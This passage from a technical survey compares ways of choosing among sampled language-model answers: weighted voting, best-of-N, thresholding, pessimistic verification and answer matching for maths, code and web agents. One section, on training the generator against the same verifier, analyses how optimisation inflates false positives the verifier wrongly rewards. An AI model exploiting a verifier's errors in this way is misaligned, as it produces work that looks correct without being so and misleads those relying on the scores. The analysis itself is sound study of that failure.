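so 30 samples were worth about 1.1. Averaging 30 estimates reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Averaging estimates is different from voting on exact answers, so these numbers don't carry over to mathematics, but the reason for the correlation does. All the samples come from one model, with the same gaps in its knowledge.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which a model's greedy answer and all 15 random samples give the same wrong answer. Under the derivation's assumptions, with ten candidate answers and a 50% success rate, the chance that all 15 samples agree on one wrong answer is about $10^{-18}$.

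Mistakes also tend to fall on the same wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), different models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Samples from a single model have even more in common than different models do.

An invented example shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. Suppose there are two candidate answers, and a sample is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of problems and 10% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap, so its average accuracy is 70%. If ten samples agree and we treat them as independent with 70% accuracy, the odds in favour of their answer are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. The real odds are only about 2.3 to 1, because ten samples are all right on about 16% of problems and all wrong on about 7%.

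Giving agreement too much weight can also change which answer wins. Suppose nine samples scored 0.7 agree on one answer, and one sample scored 0.99 gives another. Log-odds weights favour the nine by 7.6 to 4.6, but if the scores are equally informative on both kinds of problem, the odds are about 12 to 1 in favour of the single sample. A hybrid rule in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* has the same weakness, because it uses the process reward model (PRM) only when no answer has at least half of the votes.

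This problem also arises in research on juries. The main result of *The significance of independent decisions in uncertain dichotomous choice situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) is that no pattern of dependence does better than independent voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why dependence is hard to remove. If we take all the shared influences on the voters as given, their votes become independent, but under some of those influences the voters are usually wrong. A very large jury therefore reaches the right verdict only about as often as its shared evidence supports that verdict. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model to the votes of 28 language models and similarly concludes that when errors remain correlated given the truth, some error remains however large the committee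 is.

### How much of the theory survives?

Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumptions simplify the real dependence between samples. If those assumptions fail, log-odds weights may not be best, and we can't reliably convert the totals into probabilities that an answer is right. In the trap example, doing so would give 99.98% when the true probability is 69%.

The practical method depends less on the assumptions than the derivation does. A search for $b$ picks the constant that gives the most correct votes on labelled problems, so it doesn't require independence and can partly make up for shared mistakes. The vote still settles on the answer with the largest product of frequency and mean weight, because that result requires only that samples be independent for a given problem. If dependence exaggerated all the evidence by the same factor, the winner wouldn't change,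 but it can change when dependence exaggerates agreement more than the scores.

The derivation also assumes that the correct answer is among the candidates, which in practice are the answers that the samples reached. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, checked this on 150 recent competition problems, with 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. Perfect weights could therefore have added at most 9.3 points, which would have corrected only 43% of the majority vote's errors.

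## When does a weighted vote choose the wrong answer, and what helps?

With many samples, a weighted vote returns the answer with the largest product of frequency and mean score. If that answer is wrong but some sample is correct, a different rule might have found the correct answer. (If no sample is correct, only different samples can help, for instance from guided sampling.) The rules researchers have proposed for this case mostly change how much an answer's frequency counts, and each gives up some of the protection of summing scores.

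### When the correct answer is rare

Suppose 20% of samples reach the correct answer, with a mean score of 0.8, and 60% share a wrong answer, with a mean score of 0.3. Multiplying each answer's share by its mean score gives 0.16 for the correct answer and 0.18 for the wrong one, so the weighted vote chooses the wrong answer even though the verifier scores it lower. The wrong answer is three times as common, and the correct answer's mean score is only 2.7 times as high.

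Drawing more samples makes the correct answer's loss more certain. If every sample scores exactly its group's mean and the remaining 20% of samples are scattered, the vote is right about 32% of the time with 100 samples, because the frequencies fluctuate, and about 7% of the time with 1,000.

The totals in this case are so close that a small change to the weights reverses the result. Subtracting 0.1 from every score, as fitted weights might do, gives 0.14 for the correct answer and 0.12 for the wrong one. Squaring the scores instead gives 0.128 and 0.054. But if only 5% of samples were correct, the wrong answer would win with either change.

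Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, measured how often a verifier can select the correct answer when few samples reach it. The generator was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the verifier was a second model trained to write the generator's reasoning from the problem and the answer. The verifier scores a sample by how probable its reasoning is, given its answer. Korman drew 32 samples per problem, kept the problems with both correct and wrong samples, and split them by whether the correct samples were a minority. One of the two tasks was Countdown, where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target.

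| Task | Correct samples | Problems | Random sample | Majority vote | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown | majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K | minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K | majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, best-of-32 gained about 27 problems over the majority vote where correct samples were a minority and lost about 23 where they were a majority. These nearly cancelled out, so the overall accuracies were close, at 76.5% for best-of-32 and 75.4% for the majority vote. A rule that relied on the verifier only when it was right to do so would have reached about 81%, but the verifier still missed most of the problems with few correct samples.

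The Countdown results are much better. They show that an accurate verifier can pick out a correct answer even when it is rare, but Countdown doesn't need such a verifier, because a program can check an answer exactly by evaluating the expression. Korman writes that a majority vote can't beat a random choice when correct samples are a minority. The 38.8% on Countdown is a counterexample, since the correct answer can be the most common one even when most samples are wrong.

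Korman didn't test a weighted vote. It would probably have kept more of the 23 problems that best-of-32 lost, but gained fewer of the 27 that best-of-32 gained. The scores are average log-probabilities, which are always negative, so they would have needed converting to positive weights first.

### When many samples make the same convincing mistake

Summing protects against false positives that are rare or that disagree with one another. It doesn't protect against a mistake that the generator often makes and the verifier often accepts. Suppose the verifier only accepts or rejects, and the vote counts accepted samples. If it accepts samples with the correct answer $a$ at rate $\tau$ and samples with a wrong answer $b$ at rate $f_b$, the correct answer wins in the long run only if

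$$\frac{\tau}{f_b}>\frac{p_b}{p_a}.$$

The ratio of acceptance rates is therefore the largest lead in frequency that the verifier can overturn.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists how often several verifiers accept right and wrong steps on PRMBench, a test of how well they find errors in reasoning. The last column divides the first rate by the second.

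| Verifier | Accepts correct steps | Accepts wrong steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |

These rates are for steps, but under some simplifying assumptions their ratio also applies to whole solutions. Suppose the verifier accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, its verdicts are independent, and the correct and wrong solutions have the same number of steps, with a single error in the wrong one. The other steps then cancel, leaving the ratio for that one step. With Qwen-PRM-7B, a wrong answer would win if it were more than about 1.4 times as common as the correct one.

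GenPRM-7B could overturn a larger lead, but it would need far more samples because it would accept only about 0.15% of correct ten-step solutions, compared with 62% for Qwen-PRM-7B.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong steps partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because most wrong solutions contain many sound steps. A verifier that learns to label each step separately can therefore do well in training by labeling most steps correct. Agrawal and colleagues instead train the verifier on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution, so that it learns to score the right one higher. To get more wrong steps without more human labels, they take a step from later in the same solution and treat it as a mistake at the current point. The later step is relevant to the problem and may even be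 true, but the solution hasn't yet justified it.

This method, PRISM, lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. If the verifier still accepted about 95% of correct steps, the ratio of the correct-step acceptance rate to the wrong-step rate would rise from 1.4 to about 2. That would help with many shared mistakes, but not with one that the verifier accepts as often as correct steps.

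### Training the generator against the same verifier

Training can make a rare false positive common. Suppose we train a generator to get high scores from a verifier, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from its original behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues give the known solution to this problem for single steps. For whole solutions, the best new generator writes solution $y$ with probability

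$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator and $r(y)$ is the score. The exponential multiplies the frequency of whatever the verifier scores highest, whether or not it is correct.

We can apply this to the invented population from earlier sections, in which 40% of samples are correct and score from 0.3 to 0.9, and 0.1% are false positives that score 0.99.

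| Penalty $\beta$ | Correct samples | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 15% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 87% |

Mild training greatly improves the weighted vote. It is less safe for best-of-N, which with $\beta=0.1$ would return a false positive about half the time with only 21 samples. With $\beta=0.03$ or less, the weighted vote also fails if the false positives share an answer. The verifier's errors have by then affected how often each answer appears, so agreement is no longer evidence separate from the verifier's score.

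This is an inference from the formula, not a measurement, and real training rarely reaches the exact optimum. The beam search results of Snell and colleagues are consistent with it, since favouring high-scoring steps produced more bad solutions that the vote couldn't remove. The formula suggests training the generator on checked answers instead of verifier scores, or voting with a different verifier from the one used in training. A different verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the more they differ, the more it helps. Verifiers trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

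### Keeping the common answers, then choosing by score

*Best-of-Majority* proves that a weighted vote can fail even with exact scores, using an example in which a second answer is worth half as much as the best one. For the ordinary weighted vote with one answer returned, the second answer is four times as common as the best one, which must make up at most a fifth of the samples. With about 62 samples or more, the expected shortfall is at least a quarter of the best answer's value, and it approaches half that value as the number of samples grows.

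Steeper weights narrow the conditions under which the vote chooses the wrong answer, but don't eliminate them. If we cube the scores, the same construction makes the vote fail only if the best answer appears in less than about 6% of samples. A fitted weight that is zero for half-right answers avoids this failure, although an answer worth 0.9 could still win by being common, with a smaller loss.

The same failure can occur when answers are simply right or wrong, if the verifier gives half marks to a common wrong answer.

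The proposed rule has two stages:

1. Discard every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold.
2. Return the remaining answer with the highest score. (In the experiments, an answer's score is the mean over its samples.)

Frequency therefore determines only which answers are eligible. In the example with the rare correct answer, any threshold up to 20% keeps both answers, and the correct one wins by 0.8 to 0.3.

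The first stage matters because a verifier can't be badly wrong about a common answer without having a large average error. For right-or-wrong answers, this gives a simple condition. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of the scores, as before. For a wrong answer to win, its mean score and the amount by which the correct answer's mean score falls short of 1 must add up to at least 1, so their squares add up to at least one half. If both answers are above the threshold $t$, these errors contribute at least $t/2$ to $\varepsilon^2$. So with enough samples the rule is sure to be right if the correct answer is above the threshold and

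$$t>2\varepsilon^2.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a threshold just above 2% is enough. The similar condition for the weighted vote required the correct answer to make up more than 20% of the samples.

*Best-of-Majority* proves a more general guarantee that covers partial credit and several submitted answers, and shows that no rule can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. The guarantee uses a threshold of three quarters of the best answer's frequency. That frequency is not known in advance, so in practice the threshold has to be tuned.

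If the minimum share of samples is too high, the rule discards a rare correct answer, and if it is too low, an uncommon wrong answer can win on its mean score. For example, a wrong answer with 3% of the samples and a mean score of 0.95 would beat a correct one with 60% and a mean of 0.9. The weighted vote would choose the correct answer, by 0.54 to 0.03.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 generator and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics. They used 2,000 samples per problem on GSM8K and 500 on the other two benchmarks. The last column gives the range over five thresholds from 0.3% to 1.5%.

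| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Best-of-Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.7% | 83.6% | 85.3–86.2% |
| MATH500 | 86.4% | 83.6% | 86.0–87.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 50.0–56.7% |

On MATH500, the lowest threshold raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.0%. With 500 samples, that threshold discards only answers that appear once. The best threshold added another 1.4 points and beat the majority vote by five problems. On AIME, the difference between the best threshold and best-of-N was one problem. Neither threshold was compared with the weighted vote, so we can't tell from these results whether thresholding or weighted voting is better.

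The AIME results also show that the filter can remove correct answers. When the rule could submit ten answers for each problem, accuracy was 73.3% with the lowest threshold and 60.0% with the highest, so the highest threshold had removed the correct answer on at least four of the 30 problems.

### Taking the most likely winner of best-of-N

Majority-of-the-Bests, a resampling method from Rakhsha and colleagues, can help when many mediocre samples outweigh a few excellent ones. It repeatedly draws $m$ samples at random with replacement, picks the answer with the highest score in each draw, and returns the answer picked most often.

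A program doesn't have to draw the subsets. If we rank the samples from the top, the one in place $j$ wins a subset with probability

$$\left(\frac{N-j+1}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{N-j}{N}\right)^m,$$

so we can add up these numbers for each answer.

With $m=N$, the top sample would appear in 63% of the subsets, so its answer would always win, as in best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore either set $m=\sqrt N$ or choose $m$ separately for each problem, picking the value where a small change in $m$ least affects the distribution of winners. The two choices gave similar accuracy.

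Returning the answer that best-of-N is most likely to choose helps when best-of-N chooses the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, but not reliably. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, best-of-64 was right between 10% and 90% of the time. Returning its most likely choice would always solve the questions where that choice is correct, and never the others.

In the example with the rare correct answer, suppose the correct samples outscore all the wrong ones. Best-of-4 is then right 59% of the time, so Majority-of-the-Bests with $m=4$ chooses the correct answer.

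The tests covered five benchmarks and three generators, with 128 samples per question. These results are averages for each reward model over the 15 benchmark-generator pairs, using the value of $m$ chosen for each problem.

| Reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Majority-of-the-Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 65.7% | 66.8% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| GRM | 65.7% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 70.2% |
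| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 65.7% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 70.8% |

With Skywork, the newest of the three models, Majority-of-the-Bests led the weighted vote by only half a point on average, and the weighted vote was ahead in 5 of the 15 combinations. With each of the two older models, the weighted vote was ahead in one combination. Many of the individual differences are uncertain because the standard error for a single combination is usually about one point, and it is calculated as if repeated runs on the same 500 questions were independent.

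The low average for GRM comes mostly from CommonsenseQA, where the weighted vote got between 36% and 55% with the three generators, while the majority vote and best-of-N both got at least 75%. Rakhsha and colleagues don't explain this, but the cause may be negative scores, which make each extra vote count against an answer but don't affect best-of-N. If so, the comparison is unfair to the weighted vote, and converting the scores into positive numbers would fix much of the problem. Majority-of-the-Bests has the advantage of needing no conversion, because it uses only the order of the scores.

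Using small subsets hurts accuracy when the generator is rarely right and the verifier is accurate. Suppose only one of 128 samples is correct and it has the highest score. Best-of-N returns it. With $m=11$, that sample wins only about 8% of the subsets, so a wrong answer that wins more of them is chosen instead. Rakhsha and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty and by how well the reward model ranked the samples. They found that replacing best-of-N with best-of-$m$ did the most harm where the ranking was good but the generator was weak.

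False positives can also mislead Majority-of-the-Bests, as they do best-of-N, but only at a much larger number of samples. In the invented population, best-of-N is right less than half of the time beyond about 690 samples. With $m=\sqrt N$, the subsets reach 690 samples when $N$ is about 480,000. If the false positives share an answer, Majority-of-the-Bests would then start to return it. Keeping $m$ fixed avoids this.

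### Penalising answers with little support

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, introduced pessimistic verification, which subtracts a penalty for low support from an answer's mean score. Their verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning before a verdict of 0 or 1, and it can judge the same sample several times. With $M$ verdicts per sample, $n_a$ samples for answer $a$ and a mean verdict of $\bar r_a$, the rule returns the answer with the largest value of

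$$\bar r_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{n_aM+1}.$$

Setting $M=1$ gives the version Montgomery and colleagues used with single scores. With $\alpha=0$, the rule picks the answer with the highest mean score, and with a very large $\alpha$, it becomes a majority vote.

The right $\alpha$ depends on how reliable the scores are. Montgomery and colleagues used 0.5. With 32 samples, this setting subtracts 0.87 from the score of an answer that appears once and 0.10 from the score of one that appears 16 times, so an answer that appears once has almost no chance of being chosen. Shi and Jin used 0.1 with a stronger verifier. With 256 samples and 64 verdicts on each, an answer that appears once loses only 0.015.

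In that setting, pessimistic verification solved 83.3% of the 2025 AIME problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the generator. The majority vote levelled off at 70%, and coverage was 93.3%. On four problems, only one of the 256 samples was correct, and pessimistic verification selected it for one of the four. The other three needed spatial reasoning, which the verifier's base model is poor at. Such rare answers would have been very hard to select with a weighted vote, because a wrong answer with 50 samples outweighs a lone correct one as soon as the wrong answer's mean score is above 0.02.

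Shi and Jin also compared their rule with taking the single sample with the highest mean verdict. Grouping the answers helped most when there were few verdicts per sample or very many samples. They didn't test a weighted vote on the same verdicts, but Montgomery and colleagues tested both rules on the same scores and found almost no difference with 32 samples.

With more samples, the two rules can choose different answers. The penalty for any answer with a fixed frequency shrinks towards zero, so pessimistic verification settles on the answer with the highest mean score, regardless of its frequency. It therefore picks the correct answer in the example with 20% and 60% of the samples. In the invented population, it would eventually pick the false positives if they shared an answer. With $\alpha=0.5$ and one score per sample, it would switch to them at about 11,000 samples, where the weighted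 vote would still be correct.

### Unfamiliar generators and subjects

A verifier learns from particular generators' solutions to particular kinds of problems. Shi and Jin trained theirs on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its verdicts on that model's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems were 96.0% accurate, with up to 64 votes on each solution. Its verdicts were 90.1% accurate on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% accurate on those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The change of generator may not explain the whole difference, because these tests used fewer verdicts and another model had summarised Gemini's solutions.

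Accuracy can also make a verifier look better than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most of these problems, so a verifier that accepted every solution would have had high accuracy without helping to choose between answers. A verifier can learn to do something similar if it often trains on problems with only correct or only wrong solutions, because it can then predict the labels from the problem's difficulty. When Shi and Jin left such problems out of training, the verifier became more accurate than one trained on all the problems.

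The mathematics verifier of Montgomery and colleagues was also useful on science questions, where pessimistic verification beat the majority vote by 2.1 points and the weighted vote by 0.6.

When the scores do get worse, the effect depends on how they get worse and on the rule. If an unfamiliar generator's style raises every score by 0.2, the choices of rules that use the order of the scores or compare mean scores would hardly change, but the weighted vote would move towards the majority vote. In the example with the rare correct answer, the products would become 0.20 for the correct answer and 0.30 for the wrong one, so the correct answer would lose by more than before.

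If the scores instead lose all connection with correctness, the weighted vote is among the safest rules. Suppose 40% of samples are correct, two wrong answers have 30% each, and the scores are random. These are the accuracies that the rules approach with many samples:

| Rule | Accuracy with random scores |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% |
| Weighted vote | 100% |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | 100%, but more slowly |
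| Best-of-N | 40% |
| Best-of-Majority or pessimistic verification | about a third |

In the last row, all three answers are common enough to be chosen, and their mean scores differ only by chance. Scoring some problems with known answers is therefore a useful first step with a new generator or subject. If best-of-N does no better than a single sample on these problems, the scores are probably too poor for choosing an answer by mean score.

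## What can be done when answers cannot be matched?

A weighted vote can use agreement only if a program can identify which samples agree. Two correct programs can differ in almost every line, and so can two good summaries. If no two answers match, each sample forms its own group and the vote returns the one with the highest score. This is the same as best-of-N, so a single wrong answer that the verifier scores highly can win. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that majority and weighted votes are slightly less general than best-of-N because they rely on exact matches between final answers. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues wrote that majority voting doesn't apply to code generation.

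### Split votes

A milder failure occurs when the program finds some matches but misses others. Suppose half of the samples are correct, with a mean score of 0.8, but they write the answer in five equally common forms that the program treats as different. Another 20% share a wrong answer, with a mean score of 0.5. If the program matched all five forms, the correct answer would win with a product of $0.5\times0.8=0.40$, against $0.2\times0.5=0.10$ for the wrong answer. Because the program counts the forms separately, each has a product of only $0.1\times0.8=0.08$, so the wrong answer wins, and drawing more samples makes that result more certain.

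Matching doesn't have to be perfect to prevent this. If the program recognised two of the five forms as equal, that group would have 0.16 and the vote would choose the right answer. Wrong answers can split too, which does no harm. This failure is most likely when the right answer has many forms and the common wrong one has few.

Split votes may also affect agents that act in several steps. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that operates a web browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. At each step they sampled several candidate actions and carried out the most common one. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 real-website tasks averaging 17 steps each, sampling more candidates made the agent worse.

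| Candidates per step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 22.6% | 20.2% | 17.9% | 15.1% |

Lee and colleagues think the likely cause is that votes split between actions with the same meaning but different text, such as reporting "N/A" and reporting "Not found". A second language model was already merging equivalent actions before the vote, but it may have missed some because it was instructed to keep doubtful cases apart and compared only actions on the same page element.

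On an easier benchmark, GoBrowse, merging improved the vote by 1.2 points with 8 candidates and 0.3 points with 16, but success still fell from 84.5% with 8 to 82.1% with 16. So split votes probably explain only part of the decline. Shared mistakes could explain some of the rest, since when the most common action is wrong, more votes make the agent more likely to take it. The Online-Mind2Web figures also come from a single run.

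### Testing whether two expressions are equal

In mathematics, the usual remedy is the symbolic checker mentioned earlier. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses it to group answers before summing the verifier's probabilities. Many MATH answers are fractions or formulas, so the weighted voting results on that benchmark show how much the scores add when matching works fairly well.

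Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, reports that at least 99% of the mathematical answers they accept are correct, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of the correct ones. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. Settings also matter a great deal, as two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of a set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the originals.

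Some missed matches come from trivial differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025) gives the example of an interval that ends in $+\infty$ in one answer and $\infty$ in the other. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a checker rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as $448/15625$, which is the same number.

These error rates come from comparing samples with a reference answer, whereas a vote compares samples with one another. If every correct sample gives 0.028672, the vote isn't split, even though a checker would mark them all wrong if the reference answer is the fraction. The harm to a vote depends on how much the generator varies its notation, so it may be smaller than these rates suggest.

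A language model can recognise more kinds of equivalence, especially outside mathematics. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a trained model accepted 78.7%. But models can also accept answers that aren't equivalent. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 gave credit to sets that were only partly correct. On 500 MATH problems, the paper with the 0.028672 example counted these errors:

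| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 | 0 |
| Language model | 81 | 168 |

False matches can also change the winner of a vote. Suppose 30% of samples are correct, with a mean score of 0.8, and two different wrong answers have 25% each, with a mean score of 0.5. Multiplying share by mean score gives the correct answer 0.24 and each wrong answer 0.125, so the correct answer wins. If the checker treats the two wrong answers as the same, their combined total is 0.25 and they win.

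### Grouping programs by what they do

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that no procedure can decide this for all programs. Researchers instead run the programs on a limited set of inputs and group programs whose outputs agree. This makes it possible to vote on code without knowing the correct outputs, although a group can include programs that would differ on other inputs.

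Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, compared ways of grouping programs by their outputs on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, with 50 programs per problem from each of three Gemini models. A language model wrote the test inputs. One rule discarded every program that crashed on any input and chose the largest group among the rest. Programs chosen this way solved between 44% and 77% of the problems, depending on the model and how long it was allowed to think. When a crash was instead treated as one more kind of output, the largest group was right on 92% to 99% of the problems.

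The strict rule did badly because some inputs were outside what the problem allowed. If a problem asks for the largest number in a non-empty list, one correct program may crash on an empty list while another returns nothing. An invalid input can therefore eliminate correct programs or separate them from each other. A missing input makes incorrect programs look correct. For instance, a program that fails only on negative numbers will pass if every test number is positive.

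The choice of inputs mattered more than the voting rule. In one test with Gemini 3 Flash, grouping programs by behaviour solved 97.2% of problems when the language model first listed kinds of input to cover, 89.4% with random inputs and 86.6% with only the examples from the problem statement. For any one set of inputs, the three rules that used the programs' full behaviour scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another.

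Voting also had little room to improve the results, since taking the first program with valid syntax already solved 91% to 97% of HumanEval+. On MBPP+, a set of 378 similar problems, grouping programs by behaviour did better than taking the first valid one in only two of nine settings and worse in five.

Harder problems leave more room. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, used LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, with 64 programs for each. Their rule, functional majority voting, gives credit for partial agreement. If program $i$ gives output $o_{i,k}$ on input $k$, its score is

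$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1(o_{i,k}=o_{j,k}).$$

Two programs that agree on 19 of 20 inputs therefore support each other almost fully, whereas strict grouping would separate them. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a single program was right 30.8% of the time, and the vote was right 41.2% of the time. At least one of the 64 programs was right on 48.9% of the problems. These results may overstate how well the method works, since Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, which are probably better than inputs a model would write.

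The paper also compares functional majority voting with GenCluster, which groups programs by behaviour and then has a language model judge the groups against one another. Of these tests, this one comes closest to combining agreement with a verifier's scores. With a version of the model that reasons at length, GenCluster raised accuracy from 37.7% for a single program to 52.7%. Functional majority voting did about as well or better without a judge.

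Jiang and colleagues use a rule called weighted voting, but it weights each program by the share of inputs on which it runs without an error. Its results never differed from those of unweighted grouping by more than 0.8 points. Neither study shows what a learned verifier's scores would add. Those scores could help with mistakes that many programs share. Launer and colleagues found such mistakes to be common, and grouping can't remove them.

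### Asking a model which response agrees most

Universal self-consistency needs no matching program. It puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the language model to pick the most consistent one (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023, *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*). With eight responses from Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary majority vote. On free-form questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%.

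The model may miscount, which introduces a new source of error. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues went from 8 responses to 16, which they attributed to long prompts and imperfect counting. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) also reports that accuracy often fell with more responses, by about two points on a programming benchmark with a Llama model. The prompt also has a maximum length, so the method can't use hundreds of long solutions.

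Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compared universal self-consistency with majority voting on six benchmarks with short answers, using ten responses per question. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, universal self-consistency averaged 67.7% and the majority vote 72.2%. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 0.2 points, so a stronger model seems to count better. Counting may also be harder for some kinds of response. In two examples from Kang and colleagues, the model compared the answers to a word problem step by step, but gave its choice for a programming problem straight away.

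A model that reads all the candidates can also judge their quality. Lee and colleagues tried this with their web agent, using an "arbiter" that sees the current page and the merged candidate actions and picks the best one. They then tried calling the arbiter only when the votes were divided, and otherwise following the majority. These are the results with five candidates per step:

| Rule | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
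|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Arbiter only when votes are divided | 47.9% | 32.0% |

The last row is somewhat optimistic because it uses the threshold for "divided" that worked best on the test tasks themselves. Averaged over all the thresholds tried on WebArena-Lite, the rule got 45.6%. The arbiter did harm when it overruled a large majority. The success rate was 35.0% on tasks where this happened at least once and 46.9% on the others, though the first group may also have been harder. The rule combines the two kinds of evidence by using agreement to decide whether to consult the judge, rather than by adding up scores.

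### Adding up similarities

We can also replace the yes-or-no test of sameness with a degree of similarity. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation and speech recognition, picks the response with the highest average similarity to all the samples. Uesato and colleagues describe majority voting as a relative of it. To include a verifier, we can weight each sample's contribution by its score. With $U(y_i,y_j)$ for the similarity between samples $i$ and $j$, the rule returns the sample

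$$i^*=\arg\max_i\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j\,U(y_i,y_j).$$

Now let $U$ be 1 when two final answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The sum becomes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j\,\mathbb 1(a_j=a_i),$$

which is the total score of the group that sample $i$ belongs to. The largest sum belongs to the group with the largest total, so the rule returns the same answer as the weighted vote. If every score is 1, it returns the majority answer.

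In the split-vote example, suppose the similarity is 0.9 between different forms of the correct answer and 0.5 between a correct and a wrong answer. Ignoring the scattered samples and dividing by $N$, each correct form now gets

$$0.08+4\times0.08\times0.9+0.10\times0.5\approx0.42,$$

while the wrong answer gets $0.10+0.40\times0.5=0.30$. The correct answer wins although no two of its forms match exactly.

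But this depends on the similarity measure, which may count similar wording as agreement. If it gives a correct and a wrong answer a similarity of 0.95, the correct answer's sum is 0.46 and the wrong answer's is 0.48, so the wrong answer wins again. This could easily happen with long solutions that differ only in a minus sign.

An early version, described in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024), measured similarity by shared sequences of words. Newer versions use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Semantic Voting* (2025), a different paper from the one by Jiang and colleagues, compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Launer and colleagues tried this on competition programs, where it scored 48.1%, compared with 52.7% for GenCluster. This is probably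 because a program's outputs are better evidence of what it does than its text is.

Oh and Lee trained their embeddings on responses with known final answers, so that responses with the same answer ended up close together. On the short-answer benchmarks, their method matched the majority vote, scoring 72.3% with the smaller Llama model against 72.2% for the vote. The results on code were uneven. With the larger model, the method scored 75.0% on HumanEval+, lower than the 76.8% for a single sample.

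Ontalvilla and colleagues grouped the response embeddings into clusters and returned the response nearest the centre of the largest cluster. This beat choosing at random by up to 17 points on MATH500 and up to 4 points on code. With a Llama model on MATH500, choosing by the model's own confidence became about four points less accurate as the number of samples rose from 16 to 256, while clustering showed no such fall. They didn't combine clustering with confidence.

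Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, did combine similarity with a reward model's scores. Their rule adds the two instead of multiplying them:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\Big[r_i+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}U(y_i,y_j)\Big].$$

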